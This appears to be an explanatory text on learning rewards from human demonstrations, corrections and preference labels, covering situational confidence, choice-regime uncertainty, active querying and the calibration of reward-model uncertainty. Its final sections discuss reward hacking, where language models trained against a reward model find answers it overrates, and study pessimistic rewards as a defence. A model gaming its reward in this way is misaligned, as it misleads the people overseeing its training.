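Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, give the name "situational confidence" to a β that the learner infers while it infers the reward. The work extends a 2018 conference paper and borrows its central idea from research on predicting where pedestrians will walk. The learner keeps a joint posterior over rewards and values of β, and updates it after each choice c from a set C:

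P(r, β | c, C) ∝ P(c | r, β, C) · P(r, β).

The likelihood is the usual Boltzmann formula. Unlike Ghosal and colleagues' learner, this one has no task with a known reward, so it must estimate β from the same demonstrations it uses to infer the reward.

If some reward explains the person's choices well, the posterior concentrates on that reward and a high β. Otherwise, a low β fits best for every candidate reward. The robot can flag this case by checking whether the most likely β is below a threshold for all of them. It might then ask for clarification, or ignore the person's input and carry on. A low β also automatically limits how much the choices can mislead the robot, because at β = 0 the posterior over rewards stays equal to the prior.

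β and the reward appear only as a product, so values of β are comparable only between rewards on the same scale. Bobu and colleagues describe each reward by a vector of feature weights and fix the vector's norm at one.

In the coffee example, suppose a learner's only candidate reward is "upright" and its possible β values are 0, 1 and 5, all equally likely. After ten demonstrations, eight that spill 75% and two that spill everything, the probability that β is 0 rises from 33% to 97%. The learner correctly infers that a wish to keep the cup upright doesn't explain these choices if all five spills were available.

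### Twelve people and a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people who guided a seven-jointed robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The learner had three features available: how efficient the motion was, how close the cup stayed to the table, and how far it stayed from the laptop. It combined 19 weightings of these features with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and approximated the denominator of the Boltzmann formula with 1,500 computed trajectories.

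| What people tried to do | Did the learner have that feature? | What the learner inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | The right feature, with high β, from 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | No clear reward, and a very low β |
| The same, from another starting position | No | From some demonstrations, a strong wish to avoid the laptop, with high β |
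| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | An unclear answer from one demonstration, but the right feature from all 12 |

The first two tasks matched the method's predictions, and the other two show how it can fail in either direction. From the new starting position, several people who moved the cup away from themselves also happened to move it away from the laptop. Avoiding the laptop explained their movements, so the learner did not flag a problem. Pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence, because the other people had ignored the laptop, but avoiding the laptop remained the favoured explanation.

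In the table task, the learner had the right feature but still explained individual demonstrations poorly. The feature added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole movement, so the ideal trajectory dropped straight down and then slid along just above the surface. Most people lowered the cup gradually instead, which is a more natural reading of "keep it close to the table". The experiment used one batch of 12 demonstrations per task, so it illustrates both failures but can't show how common they are.

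### Deciding whether to learn from a push

People also correct a robot by pushing it while it moves, and the robot has to react too quickly for the full calculation. Bobu and colleagues' shortcut compares the push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β̂ = k / (2λ · (‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)).

Here u is the actual push, u\* is the smallest equivalent push, k is the number of dimensions in a push, and λ is the weight the person puts on saving effort. Someone who wants the cup nearer the table and pushes the arm straight down wastes little effort, so β̂ is high. Someone who pushes mostly sideways and lowers the cup slightly probably wanted something else, and β̂ is low.

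The robot then uses β̂ to estimate a hidden variable E, which is 1 if its features can explain the push and 0 if they can't:

P(r | push) ∝ P(r) · Σ P(push | r, E) · P(E | β̂),

where the sum runs over both values of E. When E is 0, the model treats the push as noise that doesn't depend on the reward. In effect, the robot makes its usual update but scales it by the probability that the push was explicable. If that probability is 10%, the robot's estimate moves a tenth as far.

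This model already covers two of the three regimes, free and reward-independent choice, but not constrained choice. The "reward-independent" label fits only loosely, since a person correcting something the robot can't represent is still acting on what they want. To learn how β̂ relates to E, the researchers asked 12 other people to correct particular features, then varied which features the robot knew about. β̂ was significantly higher for pushes that the robot could explain (p = 0.0017).

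Another 12 participants then corrected the arm in four tasks. The arm carried the cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two, and the robot's model included the relevant feature in one task of each pair. Estimating β led to lower regret than fixing it when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), and the two methods performed about equally well when it was included. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes with the estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. We should expect this, because the method reduces what the robot learns from a push that its model doesn't explain well, but doesn't teach it the missing feature.

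### Using a threshold to ask for a missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2021), the robot stops and asks the person to teach it a new feature if the estimated β for a correction falls below a threshold. The person moves the arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above the laptop outwards, and repeats this from several starting points. Each pair of positions along the way becomes a comparison, and a neural network learns the feature by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to those comparisons. The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then reinterprets the correction that prompted the request.

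In three tasks with one unknown feature, the method with the teaching step recovered the reward more accurately than a neural network that learned it from full demonstrations. Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught features in a simulator. On average, their features were less accurate than an expert's, but much closer to the expert's than to random ones.

The main experiments didn't test the threshold, though. The researchers had chosen the missing feature beforehand and told people what to teach. The results show that people can teach a feature once a robot asks for one, but not that a low β reliably indicates a missing feature.

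### What a low β can mean

Suppose again that "upright" is the only candidate reward. Any positive β then predicts an average spill below 50%, so the best-fitting β is zero for anyone whose spills average 50% or more. Four people could have that β for different reasons:

| Why the person spills | Average spill | What the learner should do |
|---|---|---|
| They move the joystick at random | 50% | Ignore the demonstrations |
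| The joystick allows only 75% or 100% | 80% | Shorten the list of options |
| A tilted camera misleads them | 60% | Correct for the camera |
| They are holding the cup clear of a laptop, which tips it | 75% | Add a feature for the laptop |

A robot that always responds by asking for a new feature would help only the last person. The person with the poor joystick has no feature to teach and might invent one to be cooperative. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 paper that their method can't tell a missing reward from a wrong model of how the person chooses.

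Giving the learner more candidate rewards makes the alarm less likely to go off. Suppose we add "spill" to the candidates in the ten demonstrations above, with the same three values of β. The probability of "spill" rises to 96%, and β = 0 gets only 7%. The learner is now fairly confident in the wrong reward, with no sign of a problem. The true explanation, a person with β = 5 who wants the cup upright but can only spill 75% or 100%, fits the data about 4,000 times better than the best of the learner's six combinations of reward and β. The learner can't find this explanation because it varies only the reward and β.

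A rich enough set of candidate rewards can also fit choices produced by the other causes. A reward that peaks at a 60% spill would fit the choices of the person with the tilted camera, and a neural network could fit a short run of random spills. This is a practical form of Armstrong and Mindermann's result that some reward will always fit. Bobu and colleagues accept that richer sets of rewards are more likely to hide a mismatch, and that detecting one then takes more data from more varied situations.

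### Treating the regime as unknown

A more direct approach is to write down each process that might have produced the choices and let the data weigh them. Let g stand for the regime. If the reward and the regime are independent beforehand, and the regime stays the same for all n choices, then

P(r, g | c₁, …, cₙ) ∝ P(r) · P(g) · Π P(cᵢ | r, g).

The free and constrained regimes both use the Boltzmann formula as the likelihood, but the constrained regime applies it to fewer options. The reward-independent regime uses a fixed distribution. Summing the joint posterior of reward and regime across regimes gives the probability of each reward, and summing it across rewards gives the probability of each regime.

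For the coffee example, let the constrained person be able to spill only 75% or 100%, and let the reward-independent person choose evenly among all five spills. With β at 5 and equal priors on the two rewards and on the three regimes, one 75% spill gives:

| Regime | Probability of a 75% spill under "upright" | Under "spill" | Posterior probability of the regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.017 | 0.205 | 14% |
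| Constrained | 0.777 | 0.223 | 62% |
| Reward-independent | 0.200 | 0.200 | 25% |

The last column doesn't sum to exactly 100% because of rounding. The six likelihoods add up to 1.622, and the three under "upright" add up to 0.994, so the probability of "upright" is 61%. This is between the 7.6% a learner would get by assuming the person was free and the 77.7% it would get by assuming they were constrained.

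Five 75% spills in a row raise the probability that the person wants the cup upright to 99.6%. A constrained person with that goal would produce this sequence 28% of the time, and no other combination of goal and choice process would produce it even 0.1% of the time.

Researchers have tested parts of this model separately. Christiano and colleagues mixed Boltzmann choices with random answers, economists have long averaged over possible choice sets, and Bobu and colleagues used a variable E to switch between explained and unexplained corrections. The three-way posterior and the calculations below that build on it are illustrations, not based on any published experiment.

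Its answer also depends heavily on the designer's assumptions about each regime. The table shows the probability of "upright" after changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | After one 75% spill | After five |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 61% | 99.6% |
| Free choice is 80% likely beforehand, and the other regimes 10% each | 35% | 98.7% |
| The regime can change with every demonstration | 61% | 91% |
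| The constraint leaves either 75% and 100% or 50% and 75%, with equal probability | 44% | 50% |
| The reward-independent person has a habit of always spilling 75% | 56% | 56% |

Five demonstrations largely make up for a poor prior on the regimes, but not for a wrong description of a regime. Someone who can spill 50% or 75% and keeps spilling 75% probably wants a spill, while someone who can spill 75% or 100% and keeps spilling 75% probably wants the cup upright. When the limit is unknown, these two inferences cancel out. A habit of spilling 75% predicts the five demonstrations perfectly, so the learner assigns 88% probability to the habit and learns little about the reward.

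The 99.6% therefore comes mostly from guessing the right constraint. A designer who picks the constraint after seeing the spills can get almost any answer, so the candidate constraints should come from tests of the joystick or from other tasks.

### Knowing the regime without knowing the reward

If we add a third reward, "three-quarters", which falls with distance from a 75% spill, and give all three rewards equal priors, the probability of "upright" after the same five demonstrations is only 44%. "Three-quarters" gets 56%, and "spill" gets 0.2%.

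The learner still assigns 88% probability to the person being constrained. Within the constrained regime, as before, "upright" and "three-quarters" predict the same choices. The small lead for "three-quarters" comes from the free regime, where someone who wants a 75% spill would produce one 60% of the time. Further 75% spills would favour the constrained regime more strongly and move the two rewards towards equal probability, so no amount of data from this menu can separate them.

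The 99.6% figure depended on considering only two rewards. Adding a third cut it by more than half, without any new evidence about the person.

### Interventions that separate the regimes

When more of the same data can't help, the learner has to change the situation, because the regimes predict different responses to such changes. The figures below are for a person who wants the cup upright, with β = 5.

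| Intervention | Free | Constrained | Reward-independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a button that keeps the cup level | Level cup 71% of the time, as before | Level cup rises from 0% to 97% | Level cup 20%, as before |
| Replace the joystick with an easier one | Level cup 71%, as before | Level cup rises from 0% to 71% | Level cup 20%, as before |
| Repeat the task unchanged | Same spill twice 56% of the time | Same spill twice 65% | Same spill twice 20% |
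| Switch to water, which they say they want level | Level glass 71% | Level glass 0% | Level glass 20% |
| Ask whether they could have kept the cup level | "Yes" | "No" | "Yes" |

The button gives the constrained person an option they lacked. For the free person, it only duplicates something they could already do, and the 71% comes from counting the button and a steady hand as one option. A constrained person who doesn't notice the button will carry on as before, and the learner may wrongly conclude that the person never wanted a level cup.

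Replacing the joystick removes the constraint only if the joystick was causing the spills. Someone misled by a tilted camera would keep spilling with the new one. People also need time to get used to new controls, so the learner shouldn't draw strong conclusions from the first few attempts.

Having people repeat the task is the easiest test to run, but it is the least informative about constraints because free and constrained people repeat their choices about equally often. It mainly identifies people who act at random. As with preference labels, it misses people who follow a fixed habit.

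The switch to water is informative, as before, only if the person's limits are the same with both drinks.

Asking people whether they could have kept the cup level is quick, but the learner has to interpret their answer as another piece of behaviour, and people who never tried may not know. Suppose their answers are right 90% of the time. With two candidate rewards and one 75% spill, "no" raises the probability of "upright" from 61% to 75%, and "yes" lowers it to 41%. With three rewards and five spills, "no" raises it only from 44% to 49%, because the learner was already almost sure that the person is constrained, and the answer doesn't help it distinguish between the two tied rewards.

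The button does much better in that situation because it offers an option that the two rewards rank differently. If the person presses it, the probability of "upright" rises from 44% to 98%, and if they don't, it falls to 2%. Asking them to choose between recordings of a level cup and a 75% spill works almost as well, giving 97% or 2%. A comparison needs no skill with a joystick, so the constraint on their demonstrations doesn't apply to it. The calculation for the comparison assumes that a person who demonstrates in earnest also labels in earnest.

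### Choosing the most informative question

Jeon and colleagues propose a general rule for choosing which type of feedback to request. The learner computes how much each type is expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward, optionally subtracts a penalty for the person's time, and selects the type with the highest result. In their experiments, demonstrations were the best choice while the learner had little information about the reward, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

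Their version assumes the choice sets are known, but the same calculation works if the learner also averages over regimes. After the five spills, the learner's uncertainty about the three rewards is 1.01 bits. The expected reduction in that uncertainty is 0.02 bits from another joystick demonstration and 0.83 bits from either the button or the comparison.

Mirenzi and Admoni (2027) point out in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* that a learner that picks its own comparisons can't gain more than one bit on average from a question with two answers, because it doesn't know the answer in advance. A teacher who knows the reward can pick comparisons that rule out more. In their simulations, a teacher who also knew exactly what the learner believed needed about half as many rounds.

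### Questions about neglected features

Recent work applies this kind of targeted questioning to people who didn't attend to everything while demonstrating. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot first sorts the features of a task into three groups: those the person taught well, those the person neglected, and those irrelevant to the task. It sorts them by how much they vary across the demonstrations and by a language model's judgement of what is relevant.

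The robot then edits its posterior before asking any questions. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. This amounts to treating the same demonstration as a free choice for some features and a reward-independent one for others. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about the neglected features, so comparisons that vary them are the most informative. The robot also tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks them to focus on those.

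Merker and colleagues simulated an arm carrying either a utensil near a stove or a cup of coffee near a laptop, with one or two features neglected. Across 20 cases, behaviour based on the inferred reward scored 13.0% higher than with standard active learning after five questions, and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain in a single case was 30.8%, after four questions.

In a study, 12 people answered ten questions for each of two coffee-carrying tasks. Editing the posterior and explaining the questions each improved the inferred reward (p < 0.001 for both), and each helped more when combined with the other. People found the questions easier to answer with an explanation, though they didn't significantly prefer having one.

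In the user study, the robot received the correct list of neglected features, so the study tests how well it asks questions, not how well it identifies neglected features. In the simulations, the robot had to infer the list and sometimes labelled a well-taught feature as neglected. It then discarded good information and started its questioning at a disadvantage.

In simulations with one neglected feature, the explanations helped at first, but performance declined as the questions went on. Someone who looks only at how close the cup comes to a person doesn't reveal how much that distance matters compared with keeping away from the laptop. One participant in the user study similarly complained of being unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

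Comparisons may also suit this problem because they let the robot recover the reward without finding out why a person neglected a feature in demonstrations. The person may not have been thinking about the feature, or the controls may have made it hard to handle. Comparing recordings avoids the difficulty with the controls and, when accompanied by an explanation, makes the person less likely to overlook the feature. Merker and colleagues didn't test people with physical limits on what they could demonstrate.

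### Choosing where to watch the person

A learner can also choose the environment the person acts in. Rewards that predict the same behaviour in one environment can predict different behaviour in another, as the two rewards for carrying a tray do when someone locks the door. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) ask which environments to use when demonstrations are hard to obtain and the environment is easy to change.

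Their method measures how strongly the expert's behaviour in each environment would respond to a small change in each part of the reward. If the behaviour would not respond to a change in some part, no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal that part. The learner first goes through each environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then always picks the environment that would provide the most information about the parts it has estimated least precisely.

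Villin and colleagues prove that, once the first phase is over, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. Having more environments makes the first phase longer but doesn't slow this rate.

The tests used sets of 100 random mazes with three goals of different value. A version of the method without the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The full version, the only one the proof covers, needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up with the version without the first phase.

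The benefit of choosing among environments depends on how they differ. In another experiment, the learner trained on ten randomly generated environments and was then tested on 1,000 new ones. When some of the ten were near-duplicates and others were unusual, choosing among them reduced the worst loss from 0.196 to 0.126. When all ten were about equally different, it reduced the loss only from 0.0315 to 0.0286.

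The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the squares they can reach are worth the same. The learner can infer this only because it knows the expert's β and knows that the goals are out of reach. Without that knowledge, random wandering could equally come from someone whose choices don't depend on the reward.

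The main results assume an expert who follows the learner's model exactly. Villin and colleagues extend them to experts who fall short of it, with an added error that grows with the shortfall. In an environment outside the available set, any part of the reward that none of the available environments can reveal adds further error, and more demonstrations in those environments don't reduce it. The coffee drinker's joystick creates the same problem if they use it for every task, because whichever drink they carry, nobody sees what they would do if they could keep the cup level.

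## Reporting how uncertain the inferred reward is

Parts of the reward remain uncertain however well a learner chooses its questions. Anyone who relies on the inferred reward needs to know how uncertain it is, so the learner's stated probabilities have to be accurate. The usual standard is calibration, meaning that claims made with 80% confidence should be true 80% of the time. Developers can't check this for an inferred reward the way they would for predicted labels, because they have no true reward to compare it with.

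### Measuring calibration

Suppose a reward model predicts which recording people will prefer in each of 100 pairs. It gives recording A a 90% chance in 50 pairs and a 60% chance in the other 50. People then choose A in 80% of the first group and 60% of the second.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins by their stated probability, then averages the gaps between the predicted and observed percentages, weighting each bin by its size. The gaps here are 10 points and zero, so the ECE is 0.05. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if people chose A and 0 if they didn't. It is 0.17 for the 90% predictions and 0.24 for the 60% predictions, or 0.205 overall. Lower is better for both.

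A model that gave A a 70% chance in every pair would have an ECE of zero, because people chose A in 70 of the 100 pairs. But its Brier score would be 0.21, slightly worse than the other model's, because it gives both kinds of pair the same probability. A low ECE alone therefore doesn't show that a model's predictions are informative about individual pairs.

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) proves that a language model judging answers gets the best expected Brier score by reporting the true distribution of preferences. If 58% of labels favour A, a prediction of q for A has an expected score of 0.58(1 − q)² + 0.42q², which is lowest when q is 0.58. This is the probability that a label favours A, so it doesn't measure how uncertain the inferred reward is.

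### What more data can remove

If three out of four labels favour A, the learner estimates that A wins 75% of the time, with a standard error of 22 percentage points. If 300 out of 400 labels favour A, the estimate is the same but the standard error is only 2 points. Even then, the learner's best guess about the next label will be wrong about a quarter of the time. More labels reduce uncertainty about the share of labels that favour A, which is called epistemic, but not the variability in the labels themselves, which is called aleatoric.

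An ordinary reward model describes each answer by a list of features and multiplies them by fixed weights. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) gives both the features and the weights probability distributions. This separates ambiguity in people's preferences, represented by randomness in the features, from what the model hasn't learned, represented by uncertainty about the weights.

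Ghafouri and colleagues propose splitting the variability in annotators' scores further, into measurement artifacts and genuine differences in preference. Suppose a reply has an average score of 60 and a variance of 400. If half the annotators always give it 80 and the others always give it 40, the variance reflects disagreement between people. If every annotator switches at random between 80 and 40, the variance reflects inconsistency. The average and variance are the same in both cases, so the designer needs repeated scores from the same people to tell them apart. Because the split covers only variance, neither part would change if everyone scored the reply 20 points too high.

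### Calibrated on labels, wrong about the reward

Suppose 40% of people prefer the longer of two answers, but 30% of labels pick the longer one regardless of preference, perhaps because some annotators skim and take length as a sign of effort. The longer answer then gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58% of the labels.

A reward model that predicts a 58% chance of the longer answer being chosen is perfectly calibrated on the labels but ranks the answers the wrong way round. With β at 1, it gives the longer answer an advantage of ln(0.58/0.42), or 0.32, when the sincere preferences imply a disadvantage of 0.41. Testing on new labels from the same source would still favour this model, which would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.244, compared with 0.18 and 0.276 for a model that predicts the sincere 40%.

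The damage depends on the habit favoring one kind of answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models an annotator as either labeling in earnest or assigning labels at random. If 30% of the labels were random and evenly split, the longer answer would get 43% of the votes, so the learner would still rank the answers correctly.

We can't tell from the labels on this pair how common the habit is. If a fraction h of labels always pick the longer answer, the share of sincere labels that favor the longer answer is (0.58 − h) / (1 − h). That share is 58% when h is zero, falls below half once h exceeds 16%, and reaches 40% when h is 30%. A learner that starts by treating all values of h from 0 to 30% as equally likely, and all sincere shares as equally likely, ends up assigning a 51% probability to most people preferring the shorter answer. A million more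 labels would estimate the 58% more precisely but wouldn't change the 51%.

Some of the uncertainty is separate from the randomness in the choices. More labels of the same kind can't remove it, but a different kind of question could. For example, when the longer answer in a pair is plainly worse, any votes for it come mostly from the habit of choosing longer answers.

An overall ECE can also hide differences between groups. If half the annotators choose the longer answer 86% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, a model that predicts 58% for everyone has an overall ECE of zero but is off by 28 percentage points for each group. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) sorts labels by the values behind them and learns a temperature for each value group. The model divides the difference in reward by this temperature, so a higher temperature moves its predictions towards 50%. When a label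 reflects several values, the model averages their temperatures. Adjusting the temperature can improve calibration within a group, but it can't correct a ranking that is wrong in the group's labels.

### How learners compute their uncertainty

With two or three candidate rewards, a learner can apply Bayes' rule exactly. With a continuous range of rewards, it can approximate the posterior by sampling, which is a common way to do Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. In Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the learner starts from one reward and repeatedly proposes a change. It always accepts a change to a more probable reward, and accepts a change to a less probable one with probability equal to the new reward's posterior probability divided by the current reward's.

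After one 75% spill in the original coffee example, a learner at "upright" always moves to "spill", and a learner at "spill" moves back 8.2% of the time. Over a long run, it spends 7.6% of its time at "upright", which matches the exact posterior. The learner doesn't need to add up the probabilities of all possible rewards, but each proposal can take a lot of computation because the learner has to work out how the person would behave under the new reward.

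An ensemble consists of several reward models trained from different random starting points, and sometimes on different samples of the labels. Researchers use the spread of their scores to measure uncertainty. Training several large models takes a lot of compute, so many researchers share one pretrained language model across the ensemble and train only a small part separately for each member. Dropout needs even less compute because it uses one network and switches off random parts of it for each prediction.

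Members of an ensemble can give different scores even when they agree on preferences, because adding a constant to a reward changes no preference. If one member scores two answers 1 and 0, and another scores them 5 and 4, they express the same preference equally strongly, but their scores for each answer differ by 4. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, deals with this by penalising scores that are far from zero. Small ensembles also give poor estimates of spread. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, calculate that the variance estimated from five members has a typical error of about 71%.

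The Laplace approximation involves training a single model and estimating uncertainty from how quickly the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values. The faster it worsens, the less uncertain the parameters are. For the 300 labels out of 400, the log-odds are 1.10 with a standard deviation of 0.12. With β at 5, the reward gap is therefore 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.02.

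For a whole network, this calculation needs a number for every pair of parameters, or a trillion numbers for a million parameters. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) therefore applies it only to the last layer, which has about 512 parameters and needs about 262,000 numbers. The learner then treats the rest of the network as certain, though a mistake there would affect every score.

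A Bayesian last layer, or Bayesian linear head, works on the same principle. Its uncertainty about an answer is high if the answer's features differ from those that distinguished the answers in the labelled pairs. Once trained, it needs only one pass through the network and a small matrix calculation for each answer. To save computation, *RewardUQ* uses a version whose uncertainty depends on which pairs annotators labelled but not on the labels they chose. This uncertainty therefore shows where data are scarce but not where annotators disagree.

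Filtering methods update the posterior after each label instead of retraining on all of them. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, do this with a method called PreferenceEKF:

1. The learner trains a network on a small set of labels and finds the 200 or so directions in which its parameters moved most.
2. It starts with a normal distribution over positions along those directions.
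3. After each new label, an extended Kalman filter updates the distribution, using a straight-line approximation to the Bradley-Terry model.
4. The learner draws samples from the distribution and converts each one back into a full network to make predictions.

PreferenceEKF was roughly five times as fast as an ensemble and over 40 times as fast as last-layer MCMC, which took more than a thousand steps per update. But its normal distribution has a single peak, so it can't represent a posterior split between "upright" and "three-quarters" without also giving high probability to the rewards in between. Zhou and Biyik say the method is mainly for learning from one annotator, and none of the five methods they tested predicted labels from a crowd well.

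### Which method gives the best uncertainty

*RewardUQ* compared four methods: an ensemble of small heads, an ensemble of adapters (small trainable additions throughout the network), dropout and the Bayesian linear head. The researchers started from general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or from versions already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. They trained on three data sets with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 samples, and tested the resulting models on a separate benchmark, RewardBench. Adapters and dropout need more computation, so the researchers tested them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

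Each method gives an interval for the reward of each answer. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two answers don't overlap. The main score gives credit for confident correct predictions and subtracts a penalty for confident wrong ones:

score = CT / (W + 0.2(1 − W)) − CF / ((1 − W) + 0.2W).

W is the share of all predictions that are correct, CT the share that are confident and correct, and CF the share that are confident and wrong. Among three models that each get 80% of pairs right, one that is always confident scores 0.40, and one that is never confident scores 0. The third, which is confident about 55% of the pairs, and wrong about only 5%, scores 0.46.

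The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads on one of the three data sets. The starting model mattered more than the method. The Bayesian head and the ensemble both rely on fixed features and did much better when those features came from a model already trained on preferences. The gains from larger models shrank as the models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

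The researchers examined calibration in detail for the general models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. All four methods had an ECE below 0.1, and the error in their upper and lower bounds was below 0.01. The low error in the bounds is limited evidence of good calibration, because this measure penalises a bound only when the observed frequency falls outside it, so a model that always put the probability between 0 and 100% would have no error. Every measure in the comparison also treats RewardBench's labels as the truth, so none could detect a mistake that those labels shared with the training data.

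Zhou and Biyik tested calibration on a simulated walking robot. PreferenceEKF had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of five methods and the second-lowest Brier score, behind an ensemble that chose its own queries. The evidence is modest because it comes from one task and three runs. The labels were also simulated from a known reward using the Bradley-Terry model, which the learner assumed too. Good calibration on labels does suggest good calibration on reward differences in that setting, but it may not with real annotators.

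### Estimating reliability along with the reward

Annotators differ in how reliably they follow a reward, and ignoring this can make the stated uncertainty wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) uses the Bradley-Terry model with a reliability parameter, β, that varies with annotator traits such as age, education and familiarity with language models. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, an annotator with a reliability of 2 chooses it 88% of the time, compared with 62% for a reliability of 0.5 and 27% for −1. In this model, an annotator's reliability is the same for every prompt, whether it is about poetry or tax law.

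The reward and the reliability are both weighted sums of known features. The learner adjusts the reward weights while holding the reliability weights fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats. Liu and colleagues prove that this converges to the true weights with enough data and repetitions, provided it starts close enough to them.

As with any β, the labels alone can't determine the scale or sign of the reward. Liu and colleagues fix both by setting the weight on one trait to 1. We can't confirm from the data that this trait makes people more reliable, so this choice is another normative assumption.

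The method produces a confidence interval for each reward, widened to allow for the uncertainty about reliability. If we drew many large data sets from this model and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true reward. In simulations, the intervals for four test rewards contained the true value 94.9 to 95.3% of the time with 600 comparisons, and 91.7 to 94.3% of the time with 200. These results support the mathematics, but they don't show that the assumptions hold, because the simulated annotators followed the assumed model exactly.

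Liu and colleagues also applied the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM. People aged 55 to 64 had a reliability 0.283 above the baseline group, with an interval from 0.277 to 0.289. This narrow interval could easily mislead, because the model assumes that everyone shares one reward. It therefore treats a group with different tastes as less reliable, and the interval doesn't account for that possibility.

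The intervals are more useful for showing when a difference in scores means little. Two film reviews scored 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18, so Liu and colleagues called it a tie. They treated the errors in the two scores as independent because different language models wrote the reviews. But both scores use the same estimated weights, so their errors are correlated. If the reviews have similar features, most of the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so the interval is too wide.

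### Growing more confident without growing more accurate

In the example with the longer answer, suppose the learner assumes every label is sincere, and 58% of labels favour the longer answer no matter how many labels the learner collects. With β at 1, the true reward gap is −0.41.

| Labels | Estimated gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.20 to 0.45 |
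| 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.28 to 0.36 |

None of the intervals contains the true value. With 100 labels, the learner still assigns some probability to the shorter answer being better, but with 1,000 that probability is close to zero.

This happens because every label adds evidence for whichever reward predicts the labels best under the assumed regime. As labels accumulate, the posterior concentrates on that reward, even if it is far from the true one. The posterior's width depends mainly on the number of labels, so it shrinks at about the same rate whether the regime is right or wrong.

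An ensemble has the same problem. If every member learns from the same 10,000 labels, they will all predict about 58%, and their agreement will look like certainty. Hahami and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the members of an ensemble can fail in the same ways. By contrast, the learner that allowed for a habit of unknown size still gave about even odds on which answer most people prefer.

### Acting on a pessimistic reward

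When developers train a language model to earn a high reward, it tends to find answers that the reward model overrates. One defence is to lower the reward wherever the reward model is uncertain. Hahami and colleagues derive a formula for this pessimistic reward:

r̃ = −λ · ln E[exp(−r/λ)],

where E is the average over the posterior. They picture an adversary who can shift the posterior towards low rewards but pays more the further it moves. By default λ, which sets that price, equals the strength of the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. When λ is very large, r̃ is the average reward, and when λ approaches zero, it is the lowest reward the posterior allows. If the posterior is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v, the formula simplifies to μ − v/(2λ).

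For example, suppose eight members of an ensemble give an answer a reward of 1, and two give it −1. The average is 0.6.

| λ | Pessimistic reward | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.96 |

If all ten members score another answer 0.4, the disputed answer has the higher average, but the other answer has the higher pessimistic reward when λ is 1. When λ is 0.1, the normal approximation falls far below the lowest score any member gave, which is hard to justify. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores provides too little information about the rest of the distribution's shape.

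Pessimism is a choice that Bayes' rule does not require. Hahami and colleagues show that a standard Bayesian treatment of the same problem, without an adversary, reverses the sign of the correction, so uncertainty raises the reward.

Liu and colleagues tried a simpler kind of pessimism. For each of 805 prompts, a language model wrote up to 128 answers, and the learner picked the one whose confidence interval had the highest lower bound. A separate reward model then scored the chosen answers. The pessimistic version scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons, which covered four ways of picking answers and five numbers of candidates. When the selection rule had no other adjustment, the gains ranged from 0.7 to 2.2%. The benefit is small, and the reward model used for scoring may share some of the learner's biases.

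None of this helps if the posterior is narrow but centred on the wrong reward. In the length example, the lower end of the interval is 0.28 with 10,000 labels, so a pessimistic learner still chooses the longer answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) states the necessary assumption that the average error in the reward stays below a limit, which depends on how much the models disagree with each other and how much the annotators do. If all the annotators misread "helpful" in the same way, both kinds of disagreement could be small and the error large. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking, but the annotators were simulated, and real ones may not disagree where the reward is wrong.

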